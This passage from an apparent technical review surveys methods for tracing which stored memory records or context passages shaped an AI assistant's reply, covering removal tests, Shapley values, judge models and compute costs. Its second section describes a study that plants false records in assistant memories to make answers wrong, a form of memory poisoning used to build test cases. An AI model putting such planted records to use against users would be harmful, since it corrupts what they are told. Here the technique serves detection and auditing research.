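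SelfCite's reward depends on the citations, unlike the rewards used to train the search agents that Khan and Bhuyan tested. But GPT-4o computed the scores in the table by judging whether the cited sentences supported the statements. The scores therefore show that the citations became more correct, but are only indirect evidence that they became more faithful.

### Removal applied to assistant memory

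In 2026, several teams tested the effect of removing records from stored memories. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MeClear*, did this to find records that make an assistant answer wrongly. They added false records to the memories of ten long conversations and produced 745 test cases, each with five retrieved records. They measured whether removing records made the answer correct, rather than the probability of a fixed statement.

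Yang and colleagues selected 285 cases in which two false records supported the same wrong answer and each masked the effect of removing the other. Removing one record at a time identified 12.3% of these false records, while a method based on Shapley values identified 83.2%. Single removals were bound to do badly on cases selected this way, but the Shapley method also found more when there was just one false record, 83.2% compared with 68.3%. A product that retrieves five records could test every combination, because there are only 32.

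*ConMem* (2026) generates one reply with a memory and one without it. A judging model then decides whether the first reply used the memory and whether this changed the content. This approach doesn't need the model's token probabilities, which outsiders often can't get, but its results depend on the judging model.

Researchers must also choose whether to repeat the search for records after deleting one. Yang and colleagues keep the other retrieved records fixed, which tests whether the deleted record influenced the reply. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which looks for the records behind an agent's harmful actions, deletes a record from the store and searches again, so another record can take its place. Searching again better predicts what will happen if a user deletes the record, but it may hide the record's influence on the original reply.

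### A used record may still be a guess

A high score shows that a record influenced a statement, but not how the record was created. Like a probe, the test gives the same result for two users whose contexts are identical, even if one user stated a diet and the other only asked for a restaurant.

A memory's influence on a reply also doesn't show who wrote the memory. *MemCalib* (2026) estimates how strongly memories affect each sentence of a reply, and one memory in its examples is a claim the assistant had made.

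A low score is also ambiguous, because it can mean that a passage was irrelevant or that the model didn't need it. To test the effect of existing knowledge, Trinh and colleagues trained models on a set of documents and then placed passages from those documents in the models' context. Scores from three of the four methods they tested tended to fall after the training.

Another test used the scores to separate passages in the training documents from new ones. The best result was 52% correct, where guessing would get 50%. The labels in this test record whether the model had trained on a passage, not whether it used the passage in an answer, so even a perfect measure of influence might do badly.

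Removing records can reveal more if the memory store records where each claim came from. *BehaviorMem* (2026) builds memories from people's online shopping and stores observed facts separately from inferred traits. Removing the observed facts lowered its recall score on a memory test from 0.612 to 0.529, while removing the inferred traits lowered it only to 0.602.

An assistant could similarly remove every record labeled as the user's own statement and check whether "you are vegetarian" remained likely. If it did, the inferences and the rest of the context would be enough to produce the claim, but the model might still have used the user's statement when it was present. Yuan and colleagues point out that when two passages contain the same fact, removing either or both cannot show which one the model used. The test also depends on the records being labeled correctly.

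### Running the test when a user asks

ContextCite's developers estimate that running it with 32 removals takes about 32 times as much compute as generating the original reply. That is probably too much for every reply, but the test works on finished replies, so a product could run it only when a user asks where a claim came from. If users asked about one reply in 1,000, and all replies took about the same compute, the tests would add about 3% to the total.

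The delay can be short, because the 32 passes can run at the same time and the same passes can test every statement in the reply. Running the test on request also avoids the problem of fitting this kind of causal test into a live system's time limits, which *DriftGuard* (2026) describes as unresolved.

A product could reduce computation further by first removing every record about food at once. If the claim stayed just as likely, the model did not need those records, and the assistant could say that it may have guessed from the conversation. Otherwise, further passes could test smaller groups. *AttriBoT* (2024) also tests large parts of a context before smaller ones, and can use a smaller model in place of the original, with some loss of accuracy.

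*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating all the leave-one-out scores with a number of model calls that doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. Each call takes more computation than an ordinary pass, and the method's guarantee requires the model to respond smoothly enough as parts of the prompt fade out. The experiments used a model with only one billion parameters. Exact scores for the two vegetarian records would still be 0.01 and 0.03 unless the software treated the pair as a single item, which the method allows.

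To test an old reply, the company must have kept the exact context and model version that produced it. By the time the user asks, a background process may have rewritten the records, and a test on the new records would not explain the old reply. Keeping every context would solve this, but the company would then hold copies of records that users had since deleted.

Running the test when a user asks for it also helps only users who doubt what they read. Someone who can't remember whether they mentioned their diet may accept "since you told me you are vegetarian". To find errors that nobody questions, the company could test a random sample of replies containing "you told me" and check the origin of the records each reply depended on.
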